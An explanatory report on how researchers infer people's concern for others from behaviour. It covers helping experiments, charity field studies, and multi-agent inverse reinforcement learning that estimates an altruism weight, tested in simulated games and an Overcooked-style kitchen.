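Batson and colleagues made it easier for people to satisfy a selfish motive without helping. In their experiments on escape, they tested whether people help only to relieve their own distress.

In a 1981 experiment, 44 women watched a student called Elaine appear to receive electric shocks. Half expected to watch only two of the ten rounds, and the other half expected to watch all ten. To vary empathy, the experimenters described Elaine's values and interests as either similar to or different from the participant's own. Each woman could then offer to take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place.

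| | Could leave after two rounds | Had to watch all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the participant | 18% helped | 64% helped |
| Elaine seemed like the participant | 91% helped | 82% helped |

The women in the top row behaved as if they mainly wanted relief. Those in the bottom row helped just as readily when they could leave, which counts against relief as their main motive. But each cell had only 11 women, so 18 per cent is two people.

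*Altruism or psychological escape* (Stocks, Lishner and Decker, 2009) addressed the objection that leaving the room may not end the distress. According to *Premature Release of the Prime*, a book chapter on the debate, Stocks ran two experiments that varied psychological escape directly, and both supported the altruistic explanation.

Cialdini and colleagues object instead that people who feel empathy also come to see the other person as partly themselves, so their help may not be selfless. This matters less to an observer estimating λ than to a philosopher asking about ultimate aims, because someone who treats Ben's hunger as partly their own will still share more when he is hungrier.

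A recent replication gives the altruistic explanation only partial support. In 1986, Fultz and colleagues tested whether people who feel empathy help a lonely stranger to avoid disapproval. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the experiment with 280 undergraduates. They varied whether the students tried to imagine the stranger's feelings and whether they believed their decision was private. Neither change significantly affected how much help the students offered, although those who reported more empathy offered more.

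Privacy had no effect, which fits the view that fear of disapproval was not the main motive. But reported empathy was only correlated with helping, and considerate people may feel more empathy and help more without one causing the other. Asking people to imagine someone's feelings may also be a weak way to create empathy. The meta-analysis *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) found that it did not reliably produce more empathic concern than giving no instructions.

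Letting people avoid a request can also show whether they enjoy giving or merely dislike refusing. Suppose Ana learns in advance that Ben will ask, and can go out instead for a reward of zero. An evening when he asks is worth 1.11 to her if she gets a warm glow from giving, and −3.28 if she feels pressure to give. She will stay in 75 per cent of the time in the first case and 4 per cent in the second.

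In 2008, DellaVigna and colleagues ran a door-to-door collection that gave some of its 7,668 households this kind of choice. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick to decline the visit.

Without a warning, 41 per cent of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this to about 37 per cent, and the flyer with the box to about 32 per cent. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, but the flyer with the box reduced the share of households that gave to a local children's hospital from about 7 to 5 per cent, and the share that gave to an unfamiliar charity from about 5 to 3 per cent. Nearly all the lost donations were of $10 or less.

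These results are good evidence of social pressure. Only small gifts declined, which would be hard to explain if the flyer had made the charity seem less worthy. People who wanted to give without spending time with a collector could have given by post or online, but only one household did. The experiment could not separate concern for the charity's work from warm glow, though warm glow seems more likely because the estimated benefit of giving levelled off quickly as gifts grew.

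The results may not apply to donations people make without being asked. In a short summary of the work, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) expect similar behaviour at charity auctions and in telephone appeals, but less so in response to letters.

### Using brain data when the choices look the same

Brain measurements might distinguish two motives that lead to the same choices. In one experiment, researchers tried to create either empathy or a wish to repay kindness in 34 people. In the empathy group, each participant watched a partner receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group, a partner gave up money to spare the participant from shocks. Participants in both groups received the same number of shocks themselves. Then, in a brain scanner, they repeatedly chose between more money for themselves and more for a partner.

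Both treatments increased generosity by about the same amount. A computer program given only the size of each person's increase identified which treatment the person had received 41 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With activity in three brain regions, accuracy was 55 per cent, which was also not significantly better than chance. Accuracy was 68 per cent with estimates of how strongly the regions influenced one another, and 77 per cent with just the three most informative of these estimates.

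So brain data can contain information about motives that a simple count of generous choices leaves out. The method still misclassified about a third of the participants when it used all the connections. It also needed training on people whose treatment the researchers already knew. Training it in the same way to separate altruists from people who help for a warm glow would first require another way to tell them apart. Neither group was clearly selfish, since people can repay a kindness without expecting anything further.

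The participants' behaviour revealed more about their motives when the researchers accounted for how generous each person was towards a partner who had done nothing for them. Empathy increased generosity mainly among the more selfish half of the participants, while the reciprocity treatment increased it mainly among the rest. The groups had only seven to nine people each, so this result needs repeating.

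### What a passive observer loses

Someone who can only watch Ana has to wait for her circumstances to change, and several things often change together. When Ben is ill, he needs onions more, but the neighbours are also asking after him and he is likely to remember who helped. If Ana's sharing rises from 80 to over 99 per cent during those weeks, her λ may be 0.88, or it may be zero and her private benefit from helping may have doubled. Watching ten more illnesses of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because the same things would change together each time.

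The options can also hide people's aims, but a single choice can reveal a lot when each option suits a different aim. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked participants to choose one drink for two guests. In one example, the four drinks had values to the two guests of 3 and 4 (the most equal), 5 and 8 (the best for the less happy guest), 4 and 11 (the highest total), and 2 and 12 (the highest value for any one guest).

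In most of the problems, however, one drink was best by several of these standards, as is probably common in everyday life. Gates and colleagues therefore collected many varied choices and used maximum-entropy IRL to estimate the influence of each standard. Concern for the less happy guest explained the choices best. The participants had nothing to gain, so the experiment compared ways of being helpful and did not test for selfishness.

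A passive observer also sees people only in the situations they have entered. When a charity collector arrives unannounced, a reluctant donor looks like any other donor. The observer cannot see that this person would have gone out if a flyer had announced the visit.

The helper's beliefs are another difficulty. Andreoni and Miller told their students exactly what each token was worth to the partner, but an observer of Ana has to guess what she thinks an onion is worth to Ben. If Ana doesn't know that Ben is ill, she will keep sharing on 80 per cent of evenings, and an observer who does know will wrongly conclude that she is indifferent to his welfare.

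Occasionally, a chance event changes only one possible motive for helping. Ben's landlord might end his tenancy for reasons unrelated to Ana, so that she could no longer expect future favours from him but he would be just as hungry. An observer can learn a great deal from such events but may wait years for one. Everyday life does have the advantage that the relationships and stakes are real. A student who divides six dollars with a stranger in an experiment may behave quite differently when sharing food with a flatmate.

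### Asking people for their reasons

It would be much easier to ask Ana why she shares. Her answer might even provide evidence about something we can't determine from her ordinary choices, such as whether she wants Ben to eat or only wants the pleasure of seeing him fed.

But answering is also an action with its own rewards. Suppose the observer thinks Ana is equally likely to be an altruist or a warm-glow giver, and she says she did it for Ben. If altruists say this 90 per cent of the time and warm-glow givers 60 per cent, the probability that she is an altruist rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. She may also be sincere but mistaken. Psychologists have long doubted that people can reliably observe their own motives. Gates and colleagues chose to study decisions partly because people do not always act as they say they do.

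Answers become more useful when the observer can compare them with behaviour in different situations. McCauley and colleagues asked their students how strongly they agreed that people should help those in need. Each extra point of agreement went with about 2.6 times as many hours of help among students who believed their decision was private, but only about 1.1 times as many among those who believed others would know. Students who cared more about displaying their moral character to others tended to offer more help, but only when they believed others would know.

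McCauley and colleagues interpret the first attitude as genuine concern and the second as a wish to avoid disapproval. This is reasonable because the two attitudes predicted helping under different conditions. But this pattern does not show that the attitudes caused the help, and a student could still have helped in private for a warm glow.

### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect record of Ana's actions and answers would cover only a small part of what she cares about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had a chance to show this preference, but anyone can predict it in a stranger, because scorpions threaten health and people value their health.

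The proposal is to have machines make the same kind of inference. People value many things as means to others, so an observer who knows some of their values and beliefs can work out more. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes

Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome is how much the person believes o changes that outcome's expected value. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she believes that a vaccine would reduce her risk of catching it from 20 to 5 per cent. If she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, it is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her, but it would be worth nothing if she believed she was already immune.

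De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL handles such cases badly. An observer who sees Miriam get the vaccine might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and would then have no reason to predict that she also wants to avoid flu. This is a real risk, similar to the earlier mistake of concluding that Ana loves chopping onions when she only wants soup. But the observer can avoid it by including flu in the model as a later state that vaccination makes less likely.

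The formula represents each of Ana's motives separately. Any warm glow from sharing belongs in r(o). Concern for Ben enters through the impact on his dinner, and self-interest through the impact on tomorrow's favour. If the observer already knows that Ana values Ben's health, the formula predicts that she will share more when he is ill and that she will want him to see a doctor.

Working back from the total of 4.39 to the three terms is much harder, because the formula does not show the observer how to divide the total among them. If the observer wrongly decided that Ana shared out of concern for Ben, every prediction based on that concern would be suspect.

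The scorpion is also an easy case, because nearly everything a person might value counts against having one in the bedroom. Predictions are less certain when basic values conflict, as when helping Ben would mean missing a friend's wedding. They also depend on people's values fitting together rationally, and evidence on habits and biases gives some reason to doubt that they do. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke because they think it is harmless. The paper offers a formula and an argument, but no experiment testing the method.

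The method would be most useful for outcomes that Ana cannot affect, such as Ben's operation in another city. An observer who is confident that she cares about Ben can infer that she wants the operation to succeed. If that inference is wrong, nothing she does about the operation will correct it, so the observer will have to ask her.

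## Recovering the weight on others from behaviour in several groups

Ben's illness helped the observer because it changed how much good an onion did him while Ana's own reasons for sharing stayed the same. A different partner can have the same effect. Suppose Ana sometimes cooks with a third flatmate, Chloe, instead of Ben. Sharing an onion still costs Ana 3, but Chloe gains only 2 from it, whereas Ben gains 5. The four versions of Ana who share with Ben on 80 per cent of evenings would treat Chloe differently:

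| Weight on others (λ) | Private benefit (w) | Shares with Ben | Shares with Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0 | 80% | 22% |
| 0.40 | 2.39 | 80% | 55% |
| 0 | 4.39 | 80% | 80% |
| −0.20 | 5.39 | 80% | 88% |

To use this table, the observer has to know that an onion is worth 5 to Ben and 2 to Chloe. The observer could try to learn this from how Ben and Chloe behave, but they may also care about Ana and each other, so their behaviour has the same ambiguity as hers. The observer therefore has to infer each person's own rewards and λ together. Villin and Dimitrakakis work out when this is possible and propose a method.

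### Behavioural models for groups

Multi-agent IRL infers the rewards of several people whose actions affect one another. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to 2010, when Natarajan and colleagues studied agents under a central controller. Later researchers turned to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and in 2019 Yu and colleagues extended maximum-entropy IRL to groups. Researchers still study zero-sum games. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), for example, looks for every reward function that fits how two opponents play. A single reward function describes both players in such games, but Ana and Ben are neither opponents nor a perfect team, so each of them needs a separate one.

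The observer also needs a new behavioural model, because the best choice for one person depends on what the others do. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to start a stew that takes two cooks or to make soup alone. The stew is worth 3 to each if both join in and nothing to someone who tries it alone, while soup is worth 1. A common assumption is that people play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own policy. Here, making the stew together and making soup separately are both Nash equilibria.

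An observer who sees them make stew every evening, and assumes a Nash equilibrium, learns only that each of them likes making stew at least as much as making soup when the other makes stew. Ana would behave the same way if she wanted to make stew whatever Ben did. Freihaut and Ramponi use a game of this kind to show how much such behaviour leaves undetermined about people's rewards.

Villin and Dimitrakakis use a different model for their theorem, the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced to allow for mistakes. In its usual form, everyone is Boltzmann-rational given what everyone else does:

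probability that a person takes action a in state s ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q averages over the other people's actions, weighted by how often they take each one. Each person's policy therefore depends on everyone else's, and an equilibrium is a set of policies that all follow the rule. With β at 1, Ana and Ben each start the stew on 80 per cent of evenings. If Ben does so, stew is worth 2.4 to Ana on average and soup is worth 1. With that gap of 1.4, the rule has her start the stew on 80 per cent of evenings too, and the same calculation applies to Ben.

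A set of rewards can have more than one such equilibrium. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) notes that equilibria of this type always exist but need not be unique. If β is 4, for example, the stew game has one equilibrium in which Ana and Ben each start the stew on more than 99 per cent of evenings, and another in which each does so on about 2 per cent. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that each set of rewards has only one, but they cite Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), who prove this only for a class of competitive games in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*.

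This mistake matters little for their theorem, because its equations hold at whichever equilibrium the group has reached. It matters more for a method that predicts behaviour from candidate rewards, which might compute the wrong equilibrium and therefore reject the right rewards.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that if the observer does not specify how people's mistakes are distributed, a quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game. The Boltzmann rule specifies this distribution, so anything an observer learns about λ from this model depends on people's mistakes roughly following that rule.

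### Adding concern for others to the game

In the model of Villin and Dimitrakakis, n people play together, and each person's total reward is

total reward = own reward + λ/(n − 1) × (sum of the other people's own rewards)

With two people, this is the formula for Ana and Ben. Two special cases connect it with earlier work. If everyone has a λ of −1, the total rewards add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. If everyone has a λ of n − 1, they all have the same total reward, so they form a perfect team.

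A person's own reward depends on the state and on that person's action, but not on what the others do at the same moment. Without a restriction like this, there would be too many unknowns. If Ana and Ben have five actions each, Ana's policy gives four independent numbers per state, while a reward that depended on both their actions would have 25. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in that case, her behaviour reveals only what each of her actions is worth on average over Ben's actions. Rewards for joint achievements are still possible, because the state can include the fact that two people have finished a stew.

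It does change how concern for others works. For two people in a quantal response equilibrium, Ana's choices satisfy

ln(probability of a in s) / β = r(s, a) + λ × (Ben's average own reward in s) + γ × (average of V over the next states) − V(s)

where r is Ana's own reward and V is the value of a state to her. The term with λ in it is the same for all of Ana's actions, because nothing she does now can change what Ben gets now. Her concern for him affects her choice only through V, when her action leads to a state in which he can do better. She passes the onion because it will be on his side of the kitchen a moment later. In a game that ended after one simultaneous move, an altruist and an egoist with the same own reward would behave identically.

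The delay makes estimates of λ sensitive to the discount factor. Suppose Ana gives up some reward now by passing the onion, and Ben gains 5 ten steps later, when he serves his soup. With γ at 0.9, that benefit counts as 1.74 when she decides. If Ana's λ is 1 but her real γ is 0.8, the benefit counts as only 0.54, and an observer who assumes 0.9 will mistake her impatience for less concern for Ben and infer a λ of 0.31.

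### What one pair leaves open

If the observer watches only Ana and Ben, nearly any pair of λs can fit. The observer can pick a value for every state for each person, as in the single-person case, and the equation above then gives the total reward that each person must be getting. Suppose that in one state these totals average 4 for Ana and 2 for Ben. If both are selfish, those are their own rewards. If both have a λ of 0.5, Ana's own reward is 4 and Ben's is zero:

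Ana: 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4

Ben: 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2

In this second account, Ben gets nothing for himself and is content because Ana is doing well. The same calculation works in every state and for any two λs whose product is not 1, so observing the same pair on more evenings would not help recover the λs.

Knowing the λs would remove this ambiguity but leave the one from potential shaping, which is the same here as for one person. Villin and Dimitrakakis first prove this, then remove both ambiguities by changing the groups.

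### Three people, each seen with two partners

An observer can learn more about a person by watching them in a second environment. From Ana's point of view, a new partner is a new environment. If she leaves an onion on the counter, Ben may pick it up at once, while Chloe may ignore it or stand in the way.

The theorem concerns n + 1 people who play in groups of n. An observer who sees each person's behaviour in two sufficiently different groups can recover every λ exactly and everyone's own rewards up to a constant. For pairs, this means watching Ana with Ben, Ana with Chloe, and Ben with Chloe. Three groups can also be enough for larger n, because the observer can choose them so that everyone appears at least twice.

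The groups are different enough if they meet the rank condition from Rolland and colleagues' test for two environments. Here the two environments differ only in whether Ben's or Chloe's policy helps determine the results of Ana's actions.

To prove the theorem, Villin and Dimitrakakis suppose that the observer has Ana's λ wrong and ask what else could change to keep all the predicted behaviour the same. They consider three possibilities.

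A larger λ adds a multiple of Ben's average own reward to Ana's reward in each state. Changing the state values V cannot cancel this out, because the rank condition allows them to shift only by a constant, and Ben's average own reward varies from state to state.

A wrong λ could still fit Ana's behaviour with Ben if her own reward were lower in exactly the states where Ben does well. To fit her behaviour with Chloe, her own reward would have to be lower where Chloe does well instead. Ana's own reward must be the same function in both groups, so it cannot compensate for the wrong λ in both.

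The observer could double Ana's λ and halve Ben's and Chloe's own rewards without changing Ana's total. But Ben and Chloe also act on their own rewards. With β fixed, halving those rewards would predict less consistent choices than Ben and Chloe actually make, and the rank condition prevents changes in their values from making up the difference.

The first two arguments work only if the others' average own rewards vary between states, and vary differently in the two groups. The theorem does not list this condition. Suppose Ben and Chloe want nothing for themselves, but Ben enjoys helping Ana and Chloe enjoys hindering her. They behave very differently, so the rank condition can hold. But their own rewards are zero, so Ana's λ is always multiplied by zero and nobody could infer it. The rank condition alone is therefore not enough. This case is unusual, and the theorem is probably right for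 most groups in which everyone wants something.

### Inferring policies first and rewards second

The theorem assumes that the observer knows everyone's exact policy and the value of β. Real records are finite, so an observer can only estimate the policies, and Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to check in practice. They therefore use Bayesian inference, which can work with whatever groups are available and does not require certainty about β.

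The direct approach is to extend Bayesian IRL. The computer proposes own rewards and λs for everyone, computes the equilibrium for each group and checks how probable it makes the recorded actions. It has to find a new equilibrium for every proposal, which is slow. Their preferred method has two steps:

1. **Infer the policies.** For each group, the computer draws many policies that could plausibly have produced the recorded actions. This step does not involve rewards.
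2. **Infer the rewards.** The computer proposes own rewards and λs, and gives each proposal a probability according to how close the policies from the first step come to being an equilibrium under it.

In the second step, a proposal's probability is proportional to

(prior probability) × exp(−c × gap)

averaged over the sampled policies and over possible values of β, and multiplied across groups. The gap is zero if the policies are an equilibrium under the proposed rewards, and c sets how strongly the method penalises departures from one. Because Ana has the same own reward and λ in every group, a proposal that explains her evenings with Ben but not those with Chloe gets a low probability.

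Villin and Dimitrakakis try two ways of measuring the gap. The first is the most that anyone could gain by switching to their best policy, which requires finding that policy. The second, the policy stability gap, compares each person's policy with the Boltzmann response to what the others are doing. It adds up each person's differences over all states and takes the largest total. This needs much less computation, because it only involves evaluating the existing policies.

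Suppose Ana shares on 80 per cent of evenings, but a proposal predicts 50 per cent. This state adds 0.19 to her gap, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If c were 10 and nothing else differed, the proposal would be about a seventh as probable as one that was equally plausible beforehand and predicted 80 per cent.

They overstate their case when they describe the two-step method as free of behavioural assumptions such as quantal response equilibrium. The policy stability gap is zero only at such an equilibrium, so the equilibrium is still the method's standard of good play, even though behaviour can depart from it. They admit that it is unclear whether either gap captures human irrationality.

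### Results in random games

Villin and Dimitrakakis first tested the methods on randomly generated games with 512 states and five actions. Four simulated people played in groups of three, which gives four possible groups. Each person's λ was between −5 and 5, and their own reward was 1 for randomly chosen combinations of state and action and 0 for the rest. Every method used 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided among the four.

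Villin and Dimitrakakis compared their methods with two existing ones. Multi-agent adversarial IRL is a 2019 extension of maximum-entropy IRL by Yu and colleagues, and multi-agent marginal Q-learning is a 2025 method that infers rewards through the values of actions. They adapted both to include λ and gave them the true β, but did not extend them to several groups.

In the table, random guessing would produce an error of 1 for λ. The last column compares each method's error in own rewards with that of the best method.

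| Method | Groups | Error in λ | Error in own rewards, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, policy stability gap | 4 | 0.024 | 1 |
| Direct | 4 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Two-step, best-policy gap | 4 | 0.392 | 5.2 |
| Direct | 1 | 0.059 | 1.8 |
| Two-step, policy stability gap | 1 | 0.352 | 7.3 |
| Two-step, best-policy gap | 1 | 1.431 | 15 |
| Marginal Q-learning | 1 | 0.855 | 23 |
| Adversarial IRL | 1 | 3.313 | 24 |

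With the policy stability gap, using data from four groups instead of one reduced the error in λ by a factor of about 15, even though the total amount of data was the same. This is good evidence that variety among partners helps. The direct method did surprisingly well with a single group. One group cannot determine λ without further assumptions, so much of the method's information must have come from the prior and the limits on the rewards. The direct method did worse in games with four players, and its average running time in the three-player games was 6,200 seconds, compared with 384 for the best method.

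Even the best result is less precise than it looks, because the errors are averages of squared differences. If random guessing means drawing λ evenly from the range −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6. That is precise enough to tell a devoted flatmate from a spiteful one, but not to reliably tell a selfish person from someone whose λ is 0.4.

In a second set of games, groups of four came from a pool of six people. Five of the 15 possible groups were enough to reduce the ambiguity substantially. The drawback of adding more groups was that each group got fewer recordings, because the total number was fixed.

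The appendix to the longer version by Villin and Dimitrakakis reports that inference was difficult when the simulated people were either very random or almost perfectly consistent. The estimates of λ were more sensitive to the settings than the estimates of own rewards. When almost all own rewards were equally likely under the prior, the estimates of own rewards were no better than guesses.

### Results in a simulated kitchen

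The second experiment took place in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with 3,420 states. Two of the three chefs worked each shift. The first chef got a reward of 1 for delivering soup, the third got 1 for cooking it, and the second got 1 for either. They could help each other by passing ingredients or block each other by standing in front of the pot. All three were slightly hostile or indifferent to each other, with λs between −0.25 and 0.

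Villin and Dimitrakakis gave each method 1,000 recordings, either from one pair of chefs or from all three pairs. They then replaced one chef with an AI partner, which maximised

(inferred own reward of the chef it replaced) + λ_AI × (inferred own reward of the remaining chef)

They set λ_AI to values from −8 to 8, while the remaining chef acted selfishly. For comparison, they built an ideal partner that knew the true own rewards. A fourth method copied the recorded behaviour of the chef it replaced.

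| Method | Pairs | Error in λ | Difference from the ideal partner's policy | Error in the remaining chef's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, policy stability gap | 3 | 0.008 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Two-step, policy stability gap | 1 | 0.076 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Marginal Q-learning | 1 | 0.080 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying | 1 | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

The last column shows how far the remaining chef's results with the AI partner differed from those with the ideal partner. With recordings from all three pairs, the two-step method came close to the ideal across the whole range of λ_AI. It even produced a kind partner, which copying could not do because the recorded chefs were all indifferent or slightly hostile.

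Raising λ_AI was meant to make the marginal Q-learning partner kinder, but the remaining chef did no better and in some cases did worse. λ_AI multiplies what the AI believes the other chef wants, so raising it also increases the effect of any error in that belief. For example, if Ben enjoys delivering soup but the AI thinks he enjoys cooking it, a more altruistic AI will leave him the pot and deliver all the soup itself. Much of this failure probably came from seeing only one pair, since the two-step method also did badly with one pair.

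The kitchen was a better test of inferring own rewards than of measuring λ. The AI partner used the inferred own rewards, but Villin and Dimitrakakis chose its λ themselves. The chefs' true λs also spanned only 0.25. An error of 0.008 corresponds to being wrong by roughly 0.3, so even the best method could hardly tell the most hostile chef from an indifferent one.

All the demonstrators in both experiments were computer programs that played a quantal response equilibrium, knew each other's own rewards and treated every partner alike. The results show that the method works when its assumptions are true. Data from real people would also test the assumptions.

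### Knowing what partners want and treating them alike

The first assumption is that people know one another's own rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. They need the assumption because people's behaviour would otherwise change as they learned about each other's rewards. If Ana doesn't realise that Ben gains more from an onion than Chloe does, she will seem as indifferent to him as she did when she hadn't heard that he was ill.

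The second assumption is that Ana has one λ for everybody. Most people care more about friends than about strangers, and Charness and Rabin's results also count against a fixed weight. Suppose an onion is worth 5 to both Ben and Chloe, and Ana has a λ of 0.88 towards Ben, who is a friend, and zero towards Chloe. She will share with Ben on 80 per cent of evenings and with Chloe on 5 per cent. A model with a single λ can fit this only by giving the onion a low value for Chloe. If Chloe's own behaviour shows that she does want it, no parameter values will fit all the data, and the estimated λ will be too low for Ben and too high for Chloe.

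Ana's own reward must also be the same whoever she is with. This can still hold if she expects favours in return, as long as the state records who has helped whom. It can also hold if she gets a warm glow from helping, as long as the glow is always the same size. But if she gets a larger warm glow from helping people who need more help, or feels more guilt towards Ben than towards Chloe, the difference will be counted as part of her λ.

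Villin and Dimitrakakis say they could relax the assumption of a single λ by letting altruism depend on the state and on past events. Letting λ differ between partners would be more realistic, but the results would then depend heavily on the remaining assumption that everyone has the same β.

### Putting people's rewards on a common scale

A value of λ means little unless people's rewards are on a common scale. The theorem provides this scale by assuming that everyone has the same β, so one unit of reward is the amount that changes anyone's log-odds by β.

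Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe all have a λ of 0.6 towards one another. Ana and Chloe have a β of 1, but Ben is more careless, with a β of 0.5. An observer who wrongly assumes that Ben's β is also 1, and who lets each person weigh different partners differently, will reach these conclusions:

| | True value | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Size of Ben's own rewards | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ana's and Chloe's weights on Ben | 0.6 | 1.2 |
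| Ana's and Chloe's weights on each other | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ben's weights on Ana and Chloe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Ben's inconsistent choices make him seem to have little at stake. Ana and Chloe then appear very generous, because they give up a lot for someone who seems to gain little. Ben appears less generous than they do, because he is as careless in helping others as in helping himself.

Both columns predict the same behaviour in every group. In general, the observer can multiply Ben's own rewards by any positive number k, divide his β by k, multiply his weights on other people by k and divide everyone else's weights on him by k. Ben's total reward becomes k times as large, but dividing his β by k cancels this. In everyone else's total reward, the changes to Ben's own rewards and to the weights on him cancel each other. Adding more groups cannot help, because the changes cancel in every group.

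An observer can rule out such changes with either of two assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same β, so Ben's β cannot change on its own, but here this leads to the wrong column. The second is that everyone weighs all their partners equally. This rules out the second column, where Ana's weight is 1.2 on Ben but 0.6 on Chloe, so the observer could discover that Ben is careless. The second assumption works only if at least two people have a nonzero λ. If only Ana cared about anybody, the observer could rescale Ben's and Chloe's rewards by the same factor and adjust Ana's λ to match, and she would still weigh them equally.

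Villin and Dimitrakakis make both assumptions. Under these assumptions, no answer would fit the three flatmates perfectly, so the observer would at least see that something was wrong. But the observer could not tell from the flatmates' behaviour whether Ben was careless or Ana and Chloe were especially fond of him.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies a related problem in zero-sum games, where the observer does not know β. Because rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing β, a careful player in a game with low stakes looks like a careless player in a game with high stakes. The paper solves this by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance. If that size is wrong, the observer still learns which features of the game matter most to the players. However, a mistake about the unit of one person's rewards directly changes the estimate of λ.

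Experimental evidence does not favour a shared β. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) found that a quantal response model fitted people's choices significantly better when it allowed β to differ between them. Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, reports that fitting a single β to people whose βs differ makes them look less rational, on average, than they are.

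The experiment from 2000 also raises a more basic doubt, because it gave little support to the prediction that larger payoffs change how people play in a specific way if β stays the same. An observer who relies on a shared β judges how much an onion matters to Ben by how consistently he acts to get one. If people do not respond to higher stakes as the model predicts, his consistency is a poor measure of what he stands to gain. The observer would then need other evidence of how much the onion matters to Ben before estimating how much Ana cares.

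## Measuring people's concern for others from recorded behaviour

The chefs in Villin and Dimitrakakis's experiments were computer programs. Oliveira and colleagues had people play in a similar kitchen and used IRL to estimate how much two groups of Americans valued another player having an onion. Other researchers have estimated drivers' concern for one another from their cars' paths.

### Sharing onions in an unfair kitchen

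Of the 300 adults who played the cooking game, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivist on average. Each participant played three one-minute rounds with a partner, without knowing it was a computer program.

In the first and third rounds, the participant had the easier side of the kitchen, where the onions were close to the stove. The program had the harder side, and it called for help every time it walked past the shared counter empty-handed. In the second round they swapped sides, and the program left onions on the counter for a randomly chosen half of the participants. With the other half, it kept all its onions.

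In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The difference was statistically significant in that round but not in the later ones. The groups also overlapped a great deal. If each group's scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that ethnicity, gender, age and political orientation together explained 8 per cent of the variation in sharing. A machine given only someone's group would therefore predict poorly how much that person shared.

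### From onions to weights

Oliveira and colleagues trained their models on the first round. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short traces, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it down. Participants put the onion on the shared counter in 476 traces (16 per cent) and in their own pot in the rest.

They described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, such as the participant's position and whether there was an onion on the counter. A neural network turned these numbers into a reward, and maximum-entropy IRL adjusted the network until a policy trained on the reward behaved like the participants. They did this separately for each group. For comparison, they trained one model on pure sharing and one on pure cooking.

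The results include these rewards, scaled so that having onions in one's own pot is worth 1:

| Feature of the game | Latino participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Onions in own pot | 1 | 1 |
| Onion on the shared counter | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Other player holding an onion | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The figures in the last row, 0.27 for one group and 0.08 for the other, are not direct estimates of λ, because the scale compares an onion in the partner's hands with an onion in the participant's pot, which is closer to being soup. The network also may not simply add up its inputs, so the value of one feature may depend on the others.

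The way the researchers cut the traces causes another problem. Each trace ends when the participant puts the onion down, before the partner can pick it up. The partner can hold an onion during a trace only if it got one earlier or fetched its own. The training data therefore leave out the moment when a gift reaches the partner, and it is hard to see how the 0.27 could directly measure how much participants valued that moment.

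### New kitchens and a donation task

Oliveira and colleagues then tried the learned rewards in six new kitchen layouts. They measured the sharing ratio, which is the average reward per step on a route that ends in sharing divided by the average on a route that ends in cooking. In the original kitchen, the ratio was 0.43 for the model trained on pure cooking, 0.45 for the White group, 0.65 for the Latino group and 0.78 for the model trained on pure sharing.

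The Latino group's model had the higher ratio in all six new layouts, ranging from 0.53 to 0.81, compared with 0.32 to 0.50 for the White group's model. The highest ratio came from a kitchen where helping took more steps than cooking, although one would expect the extra steps to discourage sharing. Part of the reason may be that the ratio averages reward over steps, so a longer walk does not automatically count against helping.

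The donation task was further from the original game. A simulated agent started with 5 units of money and another agent with 2. At each step both paid expenses of 1 or 2 units, and the first agent could keep its money or donate 1 unit. The first agent received 5, 10 or 15 units every 6, 8 or 10 steps, while the other received 2. On average, the first agent received about 1.25 units per step and the other about 0.25, while each paid 1.2 in expenses, so the other agent would run out of money without donations.

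The first agent got a reward of 1 for having money, a penalty of 1 for running out, and a reward of 0.27 or 0.08 when the other agent had money. It donated more often with the 0.27 reward, and tended to donate when it was well off and the other agent had nothing. This was still true when the researchers doubled the length of the task or changed the expenses.

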